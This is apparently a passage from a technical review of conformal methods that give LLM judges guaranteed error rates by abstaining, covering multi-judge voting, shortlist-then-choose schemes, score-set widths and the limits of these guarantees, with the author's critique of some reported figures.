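Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, let three judges vote. They collected human preferences on 1,800 pairs of replies in emotional support conversations, long-running social chats and short dialogues from English exams. With three runs of one model under different prompts, the vote accepted 97%, 50% and 57% of pairs in the three sets, compared with 82%, 35% and 46% for a single run. Three different models are harder to combine, because one model's probabilities may rarely move far from 0.5, so that it always abstains at a threshold that suits the others. Cheng and colleagues' solution, MC³, finds a threshold for each model separately, then multiplies all three by a common factor chosen to keep the errors of the joint vote within the limit. On the social chats, this accepted 46%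 of pairs, more than the 36% with one shared threshold but less than the 50% for three runs of the same model.

Their 10% limit is looser than SCOPE's because it caps wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs, including those on which the judges abstain. On the social chats, a vote among three runs of one model led to accepted verdicts on only 49.5% of pairs. Wrong verdicts made up 9.7% of all pairs, which is about 20% of the accepted verdicts.

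### Why confidence in the top choice shrinks

With more than two responses, a judge can spread its probability over all of them. Suppose one response has a reward 2 points above each of the others, which are equally good. Under Plackett-Luce, its chance of coming first among m responses is

1 / (1 + (m − 1) × exp(−2))

The top probability is 0.88 against one rival, 0.65 against four and 0.28 against nineteen, although the response still beats each rival 88% of the time. The lower numbers are correct as predictions about a single rater, who has nineteen chances to prefer something else, but they are a poor guide to whether the judge has found the best response. The top probability can also be 0.28 when three responses are tied and the other 17 share 0.16. Then the judge has no favourite among the three, whereas in the first example the runner-up has a probability of only 0.04.

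Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how well the top probability predicts agreement with people as the list of candidates gets longer. They set 20 thresholds and computed the judge's agreement with people on the cases where the top probability exceeded each one. If confidence is informative, a stricter threshold should give higher agreement. Their ranking loss is the share of pairs of thresholds for which the stricter one gives lower agreement, so it is 0 for a perfectly ordered signal and about 0.5 for a random one. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, the loss rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.24 with 10 and 0.34 with 20. For Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena, the loss rose from 0.24 with 5 candidates to 0.46 with 20, at which point the model's confidence was nearly useless for setting a threshold.

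### A shortlist, then a choice

Li and colleagues have the judge first narrow the list to a few candidates, which is easier than picking the best one, and then either choose among them or abstain.

Conformal prediction sets the length of the shortlist. For each calibration example, the method ranks the candidates by their average probability over five simulated annotators and records the rank of the response that people liked best. It then sorts the n recorded ranks from best to worst. For an error level α, the shortlist length k is the rank at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. With 99 examples and α = 0.10, that is the 90th place. Suppose the human favourite ranked first in 60 examples, second in 20, third in 12 and lower in 7. Places 81 to 92 in the sorted list then hold rank 3, so k is 3 and the judge keeps its top three candidates for every new prompt. By the same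 reasoning as for Kargi and Salinas's intervals, the shortlist for a new prompt of the same kind contains the favourite at least 90% of the time.

The judge then rescales its probabilities within the shortlist. In the example with nineteen rivals, a shortlist of three raises the leader's probability from 0.28 to 0.79, while three tied candidates get 0.33 each. Rescaling removes the dilution and separates the two cases. The judge's confidence is the margin between the probabilities of its first and second choices. Li and colleagues' default version also gives a candidate a higher score when more simulated annotators choose it and when their probabilities for it are similar.

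The threshold for the margin comes from the same test that Jung and colleagues use, applied only to calibration examples whose shortlist contains the human favourite. If ε is the tolerated error rate in this step, the combined guarantee is

P(judge picks the human favourite | judge answers) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α)

With both error levels at 0.10, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying requires an extra assumption, because the shortlist misses the favourite on at most 10% of all prompts, but those misses could be concentrated among the prompts the judge answers. Li and colleagues assume that misses become rarer as the required margin grows. This held in all six combinations of judge, dataset and list length that they checked. For GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR with ten candidates, the miss rate fell from 7.1% with no required margin to 0.3% with a margin of 0.8.

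### Acceptance and success rates

The main experiments used lists of ten candidates and a target of 81% agreement. The next table gives the results on TL;DR. "One step" applies the margin threshold to all ten candidates without a shortlist, and "success" is the share of 1,000 random splits in which the accepted choices reached the target.

| Judge | Agreement without abstention | Accepted, one step | Success | Accepted, with shortlist | Success | Agreement when accepted, with shortlist |
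|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 35% | 63.1% | 45% | 95.1% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52% | 50% | 72.6% | 64% | 95.8% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 56% | 76.4% | 70% | 96.8% | 89% |

The other three datasets gave similar results. A cascade from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B to GPT-OSS-120B accepted 81% of the TL;DR lists, and the largest model judged only 29% of these.

However, some of these numbers don't fit together. Without abstention, GPT-OSS-120B picked the human favourite on 58% of lists. With the shortlist, it answered 70% of lists and was right on 89% of those, so it was right on 62% of all lists. Abstaining can't add correct answers, so the shortlist step would have to improve some of the judge's choices, and Li and colleagues don't report that it does. The results for the other two judges have the same discrepancy.

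The success rates raise a similar problem. When Llama 3 8B used its top probability as confidence in one step, its agreement on accepted TL;DR lists averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Li and colleagues report that agreement reached 81% in 53.8% of splits, but with that average and standard deviation, it could do so in at most about a third. The one-step method's frequent failures are also surprising, because testing thresholds in a fixed order should protect its guarantee even when confidence is badly ordered. The argument for a shortlist is sound, but these experiments don't establish how much a shortlist helps.

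The lists were partly artificial. No person compared all ten candidates. The datasets contain human judgments of pairs, and Li and colleagues defined the favourite as the response that people preferred most often across those pairs. Where a prompt had too few responses, they added new ones from other language models, written in the style of a response that people had not preferred so that the new responses would be unlikely to beat the favourite. In best-of-N sampling, the candidates come from a single model and may be much closer in quality.

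### Wide sets and wrong scores

Li and colleagues' method gives every prompt a shortlist of the same length, so the length doesn't indicate how hard a prompt is. Other conformal sets vary in size, and their size might serve as a confidence signal. Gupta and Kumar tested this with their four judges, each of which scored news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They used half of the summaries to compute a cut-off q for each judge and criterion, large enough that at least 90% of the judge's scores were within q of the average human score (rounded to a whole number). For a new summary, the set contains every score within q of the judge's score.

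The sets contained the human score at least 90% of the time for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion. Across all 1,918 scores, the width of the set had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's error, so wide sets seemed to identify unreliable scores. But within a single criterion the correlation was much lower:

| Scores | Correlation between set width and error |
|---|---|
| All criteria together | 0.58 |
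| Consistency | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.16 |
| Fluency | 0.15 |
| Relevance | −0.01 |

The pooled figure mostly reflects differences between criteria. Sets for fluency contained an average of 4.8 to 5.0 of the five possible scores, depending on the judge, while sets for relevance contained 2.8 to 3.2. Knowing that judges score fluency badly is useful, but it doesn't help users decide which fluency scores to check.

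This follows from the formula. Because q is fixed for a given judge and criterion, the width depends only on the judge's score, and it varies only because sets are cut off at the ends of the scale. With q = 2, a score of 3 gives the set 1 to 5, a score of 2 gives 1 to 4, and a score of 1 gives 1 to 3. Every summary with a score of 3 gets the widest set, however easy it was to judge. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to give wide sets to the same summaries, and they take this as evidence that width measures difficulty. But the judges could agree on width simply because they gave those summaries similar scores, which usually produce similar widths.

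### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees are averages over prompts. If 80% of the accepted cases are coding questions and 20% are poems, a judge that is right on 95% of the coding questions and 70% of the poems meets a 90% target exactly. For a user who asks only for poems, the judge is wrong 30% of the time, three times the promised rate. One could calibrate separately for each kind of prompt, but this requires human labels for each. Badshah and colleagues found that acceptance rates rise little after 200 to 500 calibration pairs, which suggests that each kind of prompt would need about that many labels.

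The new cases must also resemble the calibration data. When Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold on RewardBench and applied it to the harder pairs in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the error among accepted pairs was between 15% and 20% instead of 10%. When they set the threshold on the harder pairs and applied it to RewardBench, the error was 4% to 7%, but the judges abstained more than necessary.

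Li and colleagues assume that each prompt has exactly one human favourite, and Badshah and colleagues remove ties from both the calibration and the test data. Real lists often have no single best response. Suppose 40% of readers like A best, 35% like B best and 25% like C best. A judge that picks A counts as correct, although 60% of readers prefer another response. If two responses are equally good, either may be labelled the best, and a judge that picks the other counts as wrong.

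The guarantee for a list covers only the top choice. If the judge picks A from a list of four with 81% reliability, the order of B, C and D is not guaranteed. Combining guarantees for pairs doesn't solve this, because with a 10% error rate on each of the six pairs, the chance of at least one error in the ranking could be as high as 60%.

Jung and colleagues' test could in principle apply to whole rankings, because it needs only a confidence number and a record of whether each answer was right. The number could be the probability of the exact order, and the calibration set would need complete human rankings. But a high target for agreement would be hard to meet. In the running example, raters give the most likely order only 26% of the time, so a judge that had to match a rater's exact order 90% of the time would have to abstain. A method that left B and C tied could answer more often, since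 it would need only A to come first and D last, but under Plackett-Luce that still happens only 47% of the time.
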